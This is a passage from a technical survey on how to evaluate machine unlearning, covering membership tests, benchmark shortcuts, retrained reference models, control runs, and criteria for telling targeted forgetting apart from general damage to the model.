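Benchmarks such as TOFU avoid much of this uncertainty by teaching the model invented facts shortly before unlearning them, but this may also make the facts unusually easy to remove. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared real faces and landmarks, which the models knew from pretraining, with invented ones, which they learned through fine-tuning. Under NPO with identical settings, scores on the fine-tuned knowledge fell sharply within the first pass through the data, while scores on the pretrained knowledge fell much more slowly, in both models tested.

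They suggest that fine-tuned facts are relatively isolated, and that unlearning them partly amounts to running the fine-tuning in reverse. Pretrained knowledge shares weights with other useful knowledge. They also give a mathematical argument. Let γ be the amount by which the score on the target has to fall. For fine-tuned knowledge, a developer can go back to the weights from before the fine-tuning, at no cost to other concepts that the model knew then. For pretrained knowledge, under their assumptions, the loss on other concepts is at least

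μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K,

where K, μ and ε₀ are positive constants that depend on the model and the scores. The first term grows with the square of γ, so removing twice as much knowledge can cost about four times as much. The bound is above zero only if γ is greater than 2Kε₀/μ, so it does not rule out removing a little for free.

Going back to the weights from before fine-tuning removes the target knowledge with little damage to older knowledge, but it also removes everything else that the fine-tuning taught, including TOFU's retain set. The existence of this solution doesn't show that methods like NPO find it. The speed of forgetting is more direct evidence, although facts that a model had learned only weakly might also disappear quickly.

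Researchers also need to check for real-world knowledge before unlearning, because nobody controlled what the model learned. *PULSE* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, uses only celebrities on whom the pretrained model already performs well. Performance before unlearning can also depend on the question format. In Chew and colleagues' tests, LLaVA initially scored 70 on open-ended text questions about the target concepts, but only 16 when the concept appeared in an image. One method lowered the text score by 52 points and the image score by fewer than 9, mainly because the image score had little room to fall.

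A null result is much easier to interpret when the model scored high before unlearning. With the same method, Qwen3-VL's accuracy on multiple-choice image questions went from 88.82 to 88.81 percent, so the model clearly had the knowledge and still had it afterwards. The learning rate alone can produce such a result. On LLaVA, this method appeared completely ineffective at one learning rate but beat RMU by a wide margin at a rate five times higher.

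### Membership tests on pretraining data

When the forget set comes from pretraining data, membership comparisons often do little better than chance (an AUC of 0.5) even before unlearning. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five membership scores on Pythia, a family of models trained on a public text collection called the Pile, without any unlearning. Every AUC was below 0.6 except on computer code, where it reached 0.72. For the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, using the loss as the score gave an AUC of 0.513 over the whole Pile.

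A tester would need about 12,200 records, half of them unseen, to detect an AUC of 0.513 with 80 percent power, according to the power formula used for the Harry Potter audit. A test with a few hundred records would usually give a null result whether or not anyone had deleted anything.

Duan and colleagues give two main reasons. Developers usually train large models for only about one pass over a huge dataset, so a single record leaves little trace. Unseen text also overlaps with the training data. For example, 32.5 percent of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia articles appeared in the training set. Overlap cannot be the whole explanation, because it was highest for code, where the scores worked best.

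They also explain why some earlier studies reported much higher AUCs. Those studies took their unseen texts from after the model's training period, so a score could separate seen from unseen texts by date, for instance through the events they mention. Deletion would not remove that difference, and a membership test using such a comparison group could find a "trace" even in a model that had never trained on the forget set.

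Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, asked whether the weak results came from the scores or from the models. They used an attack called LiRA, which needs much more computation. The attacker trains many comparison models, each on a random half of a pool of records, so each record is in the training data of some models but not others. The attacker then checks whether the target model's loss on a record is more like the losses of the models trained on that record or those of the models that weren't. Hayes and colleagues used 128 comparison models for each attack and trained more than 4,000 in all, with up to a billion parameters.

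After one pass through the data, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699, depending on the model, so training does leave a trace, though simple scores can miss it. One of the larger models had an AUC of 0.654, at which about 90 records would be enough to detect the trace. Repetition strengthens it. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. This probably helps explain why membership comparisons have much more room to show a change on fine-tuned benchmarks such as MUSE, where the original model's AUC was almost exactly 0, far from the chance value of 0.5.

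A model can score at the floor on an extraction test and still score well above it on a membership test, because training can leave a detectable trace of a record without making the record practical to extract. Of the 1,000 records that LiRA rated most likely to be training data, 713 were. Yet Hayes and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90 percent chance of extracting even the easiest of them.

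### Questions that a model can answer without the knowledge

A model can score well above random guessing on a multiple-choice test without having the knowledge it tests. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of WMDP's biology questions right. They also found that three language models picked the right answer 50 to 55 percent of the time when shown only the four options, without the question. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 expected from independent random guesses.

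O'Brien and colleagues say these 405 questions can be answered using shortcuts and recommend testing on the other 868. They also trained one model on ordinary data and another from scratch on data without documents that mentioned dangerous biology.

| Questions | Ordinary model | Model trained on filtered data | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 12.9 |
| The 405 open to shortcuts | 73.3% | 49.1% | 24.2 |
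| The other 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 8.5 |

The filtered model's score of 40 percent is a more realistic floor for this kind of model than 25 percent. An unlearning method that lowered the ordinary model's score to 40 percent might look only half successful, even though it would have removed as much as the filtering did. A method that lowered the score to 25 percent would probably have damaged something else.

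Surprisingly, the gap was almost three times as large on the questions open to shortcuts as on the others. Those questions apparently test knowledge too, since a model that knows virology can often pick out the one true statement among four without seeing the question. Leaving them out lowers the score a model can get without the knowledge, but it also reduces how far unlearning can lower the score.

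A second version of the test avoids this trade-off better. O'Brien and colleagues showed the model only the question, so it could not compare the options, and measured the probability it assigned to each answer, adjusted for length. On 1,076 questions suited to this format, the filtered models scored at chance level, so 25 percent is a reasonable floor for this version.

### Rare behaviours

For behaviour, the tester starts with the *base rate*, the share of prompts on which the original model shows the behaviour. Suppose a model insults the user on 2 percent of prompts, and unlearning halves this to 1 percent. With 100 prompts, the tester would expect two insults before unlearning and one after. Even if unlearning had done nothing, the chance of seeing no insults afterwards would be 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent.

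If a behaviour's rate falls from p₁ to p₂, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level has 80 percent power with about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts for each model. For a fall from 2 to 1 percent, the bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0099 = 0.0295, and n is about 1,830.

| Fall in the rate | Prompts needed for each model |
|---|---|
| 2 percent to 1 percent | 1,830 |
| 10 percent to 5 percent | 340 |
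| 40 percent to 20 percent | 62 |

The formula assumes that the tester recognises the behaviour without error. If a judge also flags 1 percent of harmless answers as insults, the measured rates become 2.98 and 1.99 percent. A model that never insults would then have a measured rate of 1 percent instead of zero. With this error rate, the tester needs about 3,050 prompts for each model.

Using prompts that provoke the behaviour more often saves a lot of work, but choosing them can make unlearning seem to have worked when it didn't. Suppose every prompt has the same 2 percent chance of producing an insult. A tester runs 5,000 prompts once, keeps the 100 or so that produced an insult, and runs only those on the unlearned model. If the unlearning did nothing, about two will produce an insult, and the rate will seem to have fallen from 100 percent to 2 percent. To avoid this, the tester has to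 rerun the chosen prompts on the original model and use the new answers as the baseline.

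## Reference models and control runs

Rerunning the original model provides a *negative control*, a run in which nothing has been deleted. Any change in the score therefore comes from chance or from the test itself. The retrained reference can serve as a positive control, because it never trained on the forget set. If a test reports a deletion in the negative control, or fails to report one in the positive control, its results on an unlearned model are weak evidence.

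The controls also show what counts as a good score. Dorna and colleagues scored eight unlearning methods on TOFU from 0 to 1 for forgetting, where a higher score means that less of the knowledge remains. GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, scored highest of the eight at 0.97, while the retrained reference scored 0.31. By this measure, GradDiff's model showed far less knowledge of the fictitious authors than a model that had never trained on them, so unlearning had probably trained it to avoid the right answers.

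A control can also reveal an error in the evaluation itself. Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, found that a published evaluation script for image classifiers left out a preprocessing step that the original model had used in training. The original model got 57.6 percent of test images right with the step and 12.3 percent without it. A tester who ran only the unlearned model through the script might have blamed the unlearning for the low accuracy.

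### A membership comparison checked against retraining

Gulati and Wunder use a membership comparison only if the retrained reference model has an AUC between 0.45 and 0.55 on it. If a model that never trained on the forget set scores far from chance, chance is the wrong target for an unlearned model.

The researchers fine-tuned two small language models on 1,000 records from each of two benchmarks, ArxivMIA and BookMIA. In each run, 200 records were the forget set, and the retrained reference started from the same base model and trained on the other 800. They averaged the results over three seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run. On ArxivMIA, the reference's AUC was 0.474 for Llama and 0.473 for Qwen, so the comparison passed. On BookMIA, it was 0.122 for Llama and 0.257 for Qwen.

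An AUC of 0.122 means that a forget-set record scored as less familiar than a comparison record only about 12 percent of the time. The forget set therefore scored like training data on a model that had never been fine-tuned on it. A tester aiming for 0.5 would have rejected a complete deletion and accepted an unlearned model whose AUC was far from the reference model's.

The problem was the comparison records. BookMIA labels each record by whether a base model probably saw it in pretraining. Gulati and Wunder took the forget and retain sets from the records labelled as seen, and the comparison records from those labelled as unseen, which come from different books. Fine-tuning on 800 records labelled as seen presumably made the models better at predicting other records from the same pool, including the forget set. This problem was not visible before fine-tuning, when the base model's AUC on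 BookMIA was about 0.46, almost the same as on ArxivMIA.

To test this explanation, they replaced the comparison records with unused records from the pool that supplied the forget set. With the models and forget set unchanged, the reference's AUC for Qwen rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They devised this fix after seeing the problem and tried it only on Qwen, so it supports the explanation only in that case.

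The leakage score in MUSE allows for mismatched records, but it divides by the reference model's AUC, so it exaggerates small deviations when that AUC is low. A deviation of 0.05 in AUC would count as 11 percent leakage on ArxivMIA with Llama and 41 percent on BookMIA. Using better-matched comparison records avoids this problem.

The rule is less reliable for a single run than for an average. With 200 forget-set and 300 comparison records, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.026, so the accepted range extends less than two standard errors either way. A complete deletion with a true AUC of 0.5 would fall outside that range about 6 percent of the time.

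### Changes that occur without any deletion

A before-after comparison needs to allow for the changes that ordinary training causes. Gulati and Wunder measured such changes in two control runs, neither of which deletes anything. A *null refit* repeats the original fine-tuning on all the data, including the forget set, with a different seed. A *routine update* trains the original model a little further on 200 new records, as a developer might do for maintenance.

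The unit in the table is the rise in forget-set loss that retraining causes, so 0 means no change and 1 means as much as a real deletion. (Gulati and Wunder also use this unit to check whether an unlearning method has affected mainly its target.)

| Run | Deletion? | ArxivMIA | BookMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null refit | No | 0.001 | −0.008 |
| Routine update | No | 0.132 | 0.063 |
| Retraining | Yes | 1 | 1 |
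| Retraining, then routine update | Yes | 0.911 | 0.947 |

Using a different seed barely affected the average loss. The routine update did change it, and on ArxivMIA its effect varied by only 0.009 between seeds. A sensitive before-after comparison would therefore show a clear change toward forgetting, even though nobody had deleted anything from the model.

The update also changed the retrained reference. On ArxivMIA, it raised the original model's forget-set loss by 0.132 and lowered the reference's by 0.089, so the distance between them shrank from 1 to 0.779. If a developer updates the unlearned model after the deletion, the fair comparison is with a reference that has had the same update. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) also calls for a reference that has undergone the same transformation.

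Wu and colleagues ran a negative control by accident. They were testing a method that slightly alters training images and their labels, with the aim that further training on the altered data would undo the influence of the forget set. On checking the code, they found that the label changes were too small for the computer's number format to register, so the labels had stayed the same. Any effect in earlier runs meant to alter only the labels must therefore have come from the ordinary fine-tuning that was part of those runs.

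### Real deletions that a test can miss

A test can also fail in the opposite direction, by missing a deletion that took place. Ziluowen Luo and colleagues studied this in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, using 502 retrained image classifiers. Each deletion removed a single training image, and the evaluator had to detect it while raising a false alarm for at most 5 percent of the models that had trained on the image.

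Many deletions went undetected, even though retraining had made each one complete and the average AUC was above chance.

The evaluator at first used only the part of the classifier's internal activations that feeds its decision, which was 36 numbers for a collection of cat and dog photographs. For 7.8 percent of the images, it detected the deletion only when it also used other activations. One of these was a photograph of an English cocker spaniel, whose deletion it first detected with 256 numbers. It never detected the deletion of a photograph of an American bulldog, even with all 512.

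Some of the 7.8 percent may be false alarms. Luo and colleagues had only one model retrained without each image, and they tried ten amounts of activation data, allowing some false alarms each time. For the cocker spaniel, the false-alarm rate was 4 percent where the evaluator first detected the deletion, but 8 percent with all 512 numbers, which is over the limit. The misses are more reliable than the recoveries. The misses also come from a hard case, because one photograph among thousands leaves a much weaker trace than a forget set of several hundred records.

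### How many features an evaluator needs

Luo and colleagues also proved that an evaluator with too few features must miss some deletions. Suppose it has to recognise the deletion of any one of n records. It reduces what it observes to d numbers, the features, and computes a score for each record as a weighted sum of them. A record's score should be at least a when that record is the deleted one, and between −b and b when the deleted record is another one. If ρ = b/a is the largest false response allowed, as a share of the correct one, then

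d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²).

The scores form a square table with one row for each deletion and one column for each record. If the evaluator allows no false responses, only the diagonal entries are nonzero. No row can then be made by combining the others, so the evaluator needs as many separate features as there are records. If it allows small false responses, records can share features, because their patterns only have to be nearly independent.

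The proof bounds how far this sharing can go. Dividing each column by its diagonal entry makes every diagonal entry 1, so the diagonal sums to n. If the table has only r independent rows, its diagonal sum is at most √r times the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Those squares sum to at most n + n(n − 1)ρ², so n² ≤ r(n + n(n − 1)ρ²), where r cannot exceed d.

For 256 records, an evaluator that allows false responses (ρ) of 10 percent needs at least 73 features, and one that allows 25 percent needs at least 16. With ρ fixed, this bound levels off at 1/ρ² as the number of records grows. A second bound in the paper keeps growing in proportion to the logarithm of the number of records. Both bounds apply only to scores that are weighted sums, and neither guarantees that an evaluator with enough features will detect anything. A tester with a single forget set needs only one good score,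 but may not know beforehand which features that score should use.

In a toy task, the result depended on the choice of features. A small network learned all 256 combinations of 16 colours and 16 shapes, then produced combinations at random. Luo and colleagues retrained it with each combination left out in turn and drew 1,020 samples from each retrained model, an average of four for each remaining combination. They counted a deletion as covered if the evaluator detected it at least 90 percent of the time and raised false alarms at most 5 percent of the time after each of the other 255 deletions.

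A simple rule that flags any combination missing from the samples covered all 256 deletions. The probability that a retained combination is missing by chance is only (254/255)¹⁰²⁰, or 1.8 percent. Evaluators that counted colours and shapes separately covered none of the deletions, although they received the same samples. Deleting the red circle lowers the expected number of red items only from 64 to 60, while the actual count typically varies by about 8 by chance. Deleting the red triangle lowers the expected number by the same amount.

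Tests of requests to delete several records also need controls in which only some of those records are deleted. A score meant to detect the deletion of records 1 and 2 may respond strongly when only record 1 is gone, and controls that leave both records in place will not reveal this. In a version with 16 combinations, Luo and colleagues calculated the best possible score for each of the 120 pairs, with false responses limited to 25 percent. All 120 met the limit when the controls were deletions of two other records, but none did once the controls included partial deletions.

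Luo and colleagues also used the toy task to test unlearning methods on every possible request. With 80 training updates, the best approximate method covered 16.5 percent of the 256 deletions. Gradient ascent and NPO, used without protection for the retain set, removed the requested combination but distorted the others so much that neither method covered any deletion. The paper concludes that only retraining covers every deletion, which holds for 80 updates. After 800 updates, the same number that retraining takes on this task, five of the 28 configurations tried also covered all 256.

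### Classifiers that recognise unlearned models

In language models, a trained classifier can sometimes find differences that a simpler measure misses. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, applied RMU and NPO to four chat models to remove the hazardous knowledge tested by WMDP. For each model, they trained a small neural network to tell the original's outputs from the unlearned version's. Half of the training outputs were answers to questions from WMDP and half to questions from MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. They tested the classifiers on responses to new prompts from both sets and to ordinary chat requests from a third.

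They report accuracies above 90 percent even on prompts unrelated to the forget set. Chen and colleagues had found no difference on such prompts with a simpler measure, which used GPT-2, an older language model, to score how predictable one model's answers were before and after RMU. The scores clearly differed on WMDP questions, where the unlearned model often wrote gibberish, but were indistinguishable on MMLU questions.

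For RMU, the classifier did much better with the model's last internal activations than with the text of its answers, and detection from text can become unreliable. A null result from text alone therefore does not show that a model's internals are unchanged.

The Harry Potter audit could detect only differences that GPT-5 had put into words. A classifier trained on many labelled answers does not have this limit and is likely to be more sensitive. However, its result is less informative, because it shows that the models differ without showing how. If it was trained only on answers from original and unlearned models, it also cannot distinguish the traces of unlearning from those of any other fine-tuning, so a routine update would be a good control here too.

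A tester who has both models and the training records can directly measure how much the loss on each record changed. Gulati and Wunder tried detectors of this kind on retrained models, where the deletion was real. The two best separated deleted from retained records with AUCs of at least 0.993. But Gulati and Wunder project that if there were only one deleted record for every 100 retained ones, just 37 to 79 percent of the records these detectors flagged would have been deleted. For example, a detector that catches 97 percent of deletions and wrongly flags 1 percent of retained records would flag about one retained record for every deleted one.

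Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, applied a similar measure, based on the drop in each answer's log-probability, to eleven approximate methods. For three of them, including plain gradient ascent, the AUC mostly stayed below their standard of 0.95. They then trained those models further to widen the drop on the forget set while holding the retain set steady. This makes the audit easier to pass, but passing is no longer independent evidence, because the developer has trained the model on the quantity the auditor measures.

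### Measures tested on models with known knowledge

Dorna and colleagues compared 12 common measures on 30 models that had TOFU's target knowledge and 30 that did not. To make the task realistic, they taught the first group the facts in different forms, such as biographies, questions and paraphrases. They trained the second group on similar material without the facts.

They also used about 400 unlearned models to check whether a measure's finding of successful unlearning holds up when the model is later changed. They excluded models that had lost more than 20 percent of their usefulness and, for each measure, models that did not count as unlearned by that measure. In one check, they stored a model's weights with only 4 bits each (*quantisation*), which adds no information and so should not bring knowledge back. In the other, they trained both the unlearned model and the retrained reference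 on the forget set. The score for this second check is the reference's gain divided by the unlearned model's gain, capped at 1, so 0.5 means that the unlearned model gained twice as much as the reference.

| Measure | AUC, models with and without the knowledge | Quantisation score | Relearning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Loss-based membership score | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
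| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Word overlap | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

Extraction strength did best overall. It measures how little of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest. With 30 models in each group, an AUC around 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the order of the top three measures is uncertain. The gap between them and the paraphrase measure is much larger.

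A measure can have a high AUC in this test and still be unsafe to use on unlearned models. The truth ratio was the best at separating the 60 models, none of which had gone through unlearning, but it had one of the lowest relearning scores. An unlearning method can change a model's truth ratios without removing the facts, and a test on ordinary trained models would not show this. Positive controls should therefore include models that a known method has altered without removing the facts.

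### Objections to the retrained reference

The most common objection to retraining is that it takes too much compute. Gulati and Wunder reply that a tester only has to retrain while validating the test, and can then use the test on many requests. If a developer had the compute to retrain for every request, they could release the retrained model. This reply works for fine-tuning, where the tester knows the training records and can repeat the procedure with little compute. It doesn't help with pretraining data, which the tester often cannot see.

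*Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", accepts a substitute in such cases if it is the strongest one available and the paper using it states what it is. Small fine-tuning experiments need the least compute, but their results may not apply to facts learned in pretraining. Chew and colleagues found that facts learned in fine-tuning disappeared much faster under unlearning.

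For hazardous knowledge, a closer substitute is a data-filtered model, such as the one O'Brien and colleagues trained without documents on dangerous biology. Training such a model and its ordinary counterpart is expensive, but other researchers can then use the pair to test many unlearning methods on the ordinary model. The filtered model is less useful for comparison with a model a company has already released, because differences in size and training data would also affect the results. The filter may also let some dangerous material through.

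Other researchers try to evaluate unlearning without a reference model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, proposed a test for image classifiers that needs only the unlearned model, some images known to be in its training data and some known not to be. They split a set of images at random into two halves and calculate a standard measure of statistical dependence between the model's activations for the two halves. Sets from the training data tend to score higher, so the researchers check whether the forget set scores more like the known training images or the images known not to be in the training data.

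They validated the test on retrained models, where they knew the right answer. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images per set, it classified sets with an F1 score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. With a simpler network and pictures of house numbers, the score was only 0.62. They then applied the test to four unlearning methods. A common membership attack had nearly the same success rate, between 0.29 and 0.30, on three of the methods and on the retrained reference. The new test found large differences that this attack had not detected. It rated 87 percent of forget-set samples as unseen for the reference, 84 percent for a method that trains on random labels, 52 percent for SalUn and 3 percent for a method called Unroll.

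Zhang and colleagues propose that training on images together makes the images' activations depend on one another. But because their test pairs images from the two halves at random, its score may mostly reflect how widely the activations are spread. General damage could change that spread too, and they acknowledge that the test may pick up general forgetting. The test avoids retraining for each request, but they still had to validate it on retrained models.

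Another objection is that the reference model is the wrong target when the aim is to remove a capability. *Position* holds that unlearning should not suppress a capability the reference model has. That follows from the data-level aim, but not from the knowledge-level aim of most safety work.

When the removed records are chosen at random, however, matching the reference is clearly right, and low accuracy on the forget set is a bad sign. Wu and colleagues removed 5,000 random images from CIFAR-10 and retrained. The retrained models still classified 94.75 percent of the removed images correctly, compared with 94.35 percent of the test images. The two figures should be about equal because the retrained models trained on neither set, and both sets contain the same kind of images. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy to 20 percent on both the removed images and the test images.

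The objection is therefore to the target, and controls are still needed because anyone who wants to remove a capability has to know how a model without it would score. Researchers can get that score from the data-filtered model but not from a model retrained without a few particular documents.

### Seeds, training order and criteria set in advance

Retraining with a different seed gives a different reference, and unlearning adds its own variation. *SUPREME* (2026), which presents a software framework for testing image unlearning, ran several methods with ten seeds each and compared their accuracy on the forget set with that of the retrained reference. A method that trains on random labels averaged 49 percentage points below the reference, with a standard deviation of 34 points, so a single run could have landed close to the reference or far below it. Even with ten runs, the 95 percent interval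 for that average extends about 24 points either way.

*On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) points out that papers often repeat only the unlearning step, starting from the same original model each time, so their results leave out the variation between original models. A method with no randomness will then give the same result every time, which looks like perfect reliability. The paper shows for image classifiers that results from a single original model can be unrepresentative. The remedy is to train several original models and several reference models, and to check whether an unlearned model differs from the references by more than the references differ from one another.

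The order of training can also affect how much unlearning changes a model. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned language models on the same four datasets in four different orders. They then used the same procedure to unlearn one of the datasets, which had taught the models to refuse harmful requests. With gradient ascent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 if the refusal data had come first in training and by 2.9 if it had come last.

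Yu and colleagues conclude that methods that use only the forget set cannot reliably match the retrained reference, because they ignore the training order. They prove a version of this for gradient ascent on a linear model. If two original models were trained in different orders, each step multiplies the difference between them, in the directions that the forget set affects, by a factor greater than 1. The difference grows exponentially until at least one model is far from the reference. The theorem depends largely on gradient ascent having no stopping point, and it does not rule out a close match after a few steps. It also does not cover methods that train on the retain set as well. The result gives testers a reason to train the reference in the same order as the original model.

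When results vary this much, a researcher can easily find some seed or measure on which a method succeeds. Wu and colleagues guarded against this by setting pass criteria before the final comparisons and keeping all settings fixed across three seeds, each with its own retrained reference. The method with altered images failed with all three seeds, both when used to delete data directly and when used to give another unlearning method a faster start. It passed with one seed of three when used to protect accuracy while another method did the forgetting.

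To pass in that last role, the method had to do at least as well as ordinary training on the retain set. Accuracy on retained and test images could not fall, at least one of the two had to rise, and a membership measure could not move further from the reference's value. With one seed, the method failed because accuracy on retained images was 0.018 percentage points lower, or eight images out of 45,000. With another, the run was the best of the three on accuracy, which rose by about 1.4 points on both sets, but it failed because the membership measure moved 2.1 points further from the reference.

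Setting criteria in advance stops a researcher from choosing the most flattering one later, but it does not make the criteria precise. These criteria had no margin for chance differences, so a method with no effect would meet each of the three conditions about half the time. If the conditions were independent, each seed would have about a one in eight chance of meeting all three, and at least one of three seeds would pass about a third of the time.

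## Telling targeted forgetting from general damage

A method can pass a test of forgetting by ruining the model. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) compares methods for making an image classifier unlearn 100 randomly chosen classes. After gradient ascent, the classifier recognised only 1.5 percent of the images in those classes, close to the zero percent recognised by a reference model retrained without them. But it also recognised only 11.4 percent of the images in the classes it was meant to keep, compared with 76.0 percent for the reference. Another method, DUCK, scored 0.9 percent on the forgotten classes and 74.6 percent on the others.

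Unlearning is *selective* if it changes the model's performance on the forget set much more than on comparable material the model was meant to keep. The material has to be comparable because some knowledge is more fragile. Facts learned in a short fine-tuning run seem to disappear faster than facts from pretraining, so almost any damage might affect performance on questions about TOFU's invented authors more than on a test of general knowledge. That difference would look like selectivity even if the method had no particular effect on its target.

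A low score on the forget set cannot show that unlearning was selective, because it doesn't measure the effect on material the model should keep. A membership AUC also leaves this material out, since it compares the forget set with text the model never trained on. Suppose training lowered the loss on the forget set by 0.8, and unlearning then makes the model so bad at predicting text that its loss on everything is around 12. Little of the 0.8 advantage is likely to remain, and the AUC moves towards 0.5. Running the same membership test on the retain set can check for this. If those records have also become hard to distinguish from unseen text, unlearning has affected more than the forget set.

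### Two measures of selectivity

Kim and colleagues measure selectivity by a difference. Their *targeted forgetting effect* is

E = (rise in loss on the forget set) − (rise in loss on the retain set).

For one small step of gradient ascent, this is approximately

E ≈ η · (⟨g_F, g_F⟩ − ⟨g_F, g_R⟩),

where η is the step size and g_F and g_R are the gradients for the forget set and the retain set. The first product is the squared length of g_F. The second can exceed it only if g_R is longer than g_F, so if the model has learned both sets about equally well, the first step will nearly always give a positive E. A positive value is therefore a low bar, and the tester has to look at its size.

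Gulati and Wunder divide by the effect of a real deletion. Their *targeted shift fraction* for a set of records is

shift = (rise in loss on those records after unlearning) / (rise in loss on the forget set after retraining).

Both sets use the same denominator because retraining may hardly change the loss on the retain set, and dividing by a number near zero would give meaningless results. To count as selective, a model must have a shift of at least 0.50 on the forget set and at most 0.20, in absolute value, on the retain set.

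Suppose that retraining raises the forget-set loss by 0.8. The table applies both measures to two imaginary unlearned models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in forget-set loss | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Rise in retain-set loss | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Targeted forgetting effect | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Shift on the forget set | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| Shift on the retain set | 1.125 | 0.0625 |
| Verdict | General damage | Selective |

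Model A has forgotten more of the forget set than Model B, but it has also lost almost as much of what it was supposed to keep. A tester who looked only at the forget set would miss that loss and prefer Model A.

The difference alone can mislead when the damage is severe. If the losses had risen by 10 and 9, E would be 1.0, more than twice Model B's value. But the shift on the retain set would be 11.25, so the model would fail by a wide margin.

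Selectivity also depends on when the developer stops training. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with gradient ascent, the average probability of the right answer had fallen by 0.074 on the forget set and 0.004 on the retain set after 12 steps. After 60 steps, the falls were 0.683 and 0.337. The fall on the forget set was much larger by then, but it was only about twice the fall on the retain set, compared with about 18 times after 12 steps.

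### Joint criteria for each model

Besides selectivity, Gulati and Wunder set two other requirements. The membership AUC must be between 0.45 and 0.55, on a comparison they first validated on a retrained reference. The model's *perplexity* (e raised to the power of its loss) may rise by at most 10 percent on the retain set and on held-out text. A model also fails if its training run breaks down numerically.

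Each requirement can catch failures that the others miss. The shift on the forget set has no upper limit, so a model that had learned to avoid the forgotten text could pass that test, but its membership AUC would probably be far from 0.5. Limiting the rise in perplexity to 10 percent limits the rise in loss to about 0.095. In the example above, this is stricter than the limit on the retain set's shift, which would allow 0.16. If retraining raised the forget-set loss by only 0.3, the limit on the retain set's shift would be stricter.

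Only one comparison, which used ArxivMIA records with a small Llama model, was both valid and used to judge approximate methods. In it, the retrained reference met every criterion with all three seeds, but no approximate method did. Gulati and Wunder tried many settings of three methods: gradient ascent with training on the retain set, NPO with the same kind of training, and SCRUB. Weak settings of gradient ascent changed the model too little, and stronger ones damaged it. No setting of NPO or SCRUB met all the criteria at once.

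The membership test would have accepted some of the damaged models. Gulati and Wunder ran gradient ascent at seven strengths, and at four of them the average AUC fell within the accepted range. All four failed on perplexity, which rose on the retain set by an average factor of 12.74 at the best setting and 4.93 × 10⁷ at the worst. At the worst setting, the loss of at least one model must have risen by 17.7 or more. Giving all of Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens the same probability would produce a loss of only 11.8, so that model predicted the text far worse than uniform guessing would.

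The same thing happened on BookMIA after Gulati and Wunder replaced the badly matched comparison records. An aggressive run of gradient ascent had an average AUC of 0.501, closer to 0.5 than the retrained reference's 0.523. Two of its three models had collapsed, and all three failed on perplexity.

These verdicts apply to two small models, light fine-tuning and at most 100 updates. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) found a similar pattern on TOFU with eleven existing methods. Six of them, including NPO, forgot too little, with forgetting scores 0.09 to 0.49 below the retrained reference. The other five, including RMU and plain gradient ascent, lost usefulness, with usefulness scores 0.16 to 0.56 below the reference. On average, the paper's own method, SHIFT, came within 0.02 of the reference on both scores. The trade-off is therefore probably avoidable, though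 an average over nine settings does not show that every model passed.

### Why averages over seeds can mislead

A method can meet all the criteria on average even if no single model it produces meets all of them. The table shows three hypothetical models made by the same method with different seeds.

| | Shift on the forget set | Shift on the retain set | Selective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 0.90 | 0.44 | No, too much damage |
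| Seed 2 | 0.35 | 0.05 | No, too little forgetting |
| Seed 3 | 0.40 | 0.05 | No, too little forgetting |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.18 | Yes |

An average over three models can look like targeted forgetting when one model is damaged and the other two barely changed. The damaged model contributes most of the forgetting, while the other two keep the average damage low, and no model has the average values. Gulati and Wunder found a real case with gradient ascent at a strength of 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. The averages met the limits for shift and perplexity, but only one of the three models met both, and none passed the membership test. Four strengths looked successful by membership, but even the lowest of them, 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, ruined performance on the retain set, though it was only about a third higher than 2.6 × 10⁻⁵.

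They therefore judge each model separately. A setting passes if all its models pass, fails if all fail, and is otherwise inconclusive. The drawback is that chance can make a good model miss a narrow range. A complete deletion with a true AUC of 0.5 would miss the membership range about 6 percent of the time, so at least one of three such models would miss it about 17 percent of the time. More test records would reduce that risk.

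### General benchmarks and close neighbours

Whether unlearning looks selective depends heavily on what the tester decides the model should keep. Many papers use MMLU, a broad benchmark. If unlearning destroyed all of a model's knowledge of a topic that makes up 2 percent of the questions, the overall score would fall by at most 2 percentage points.

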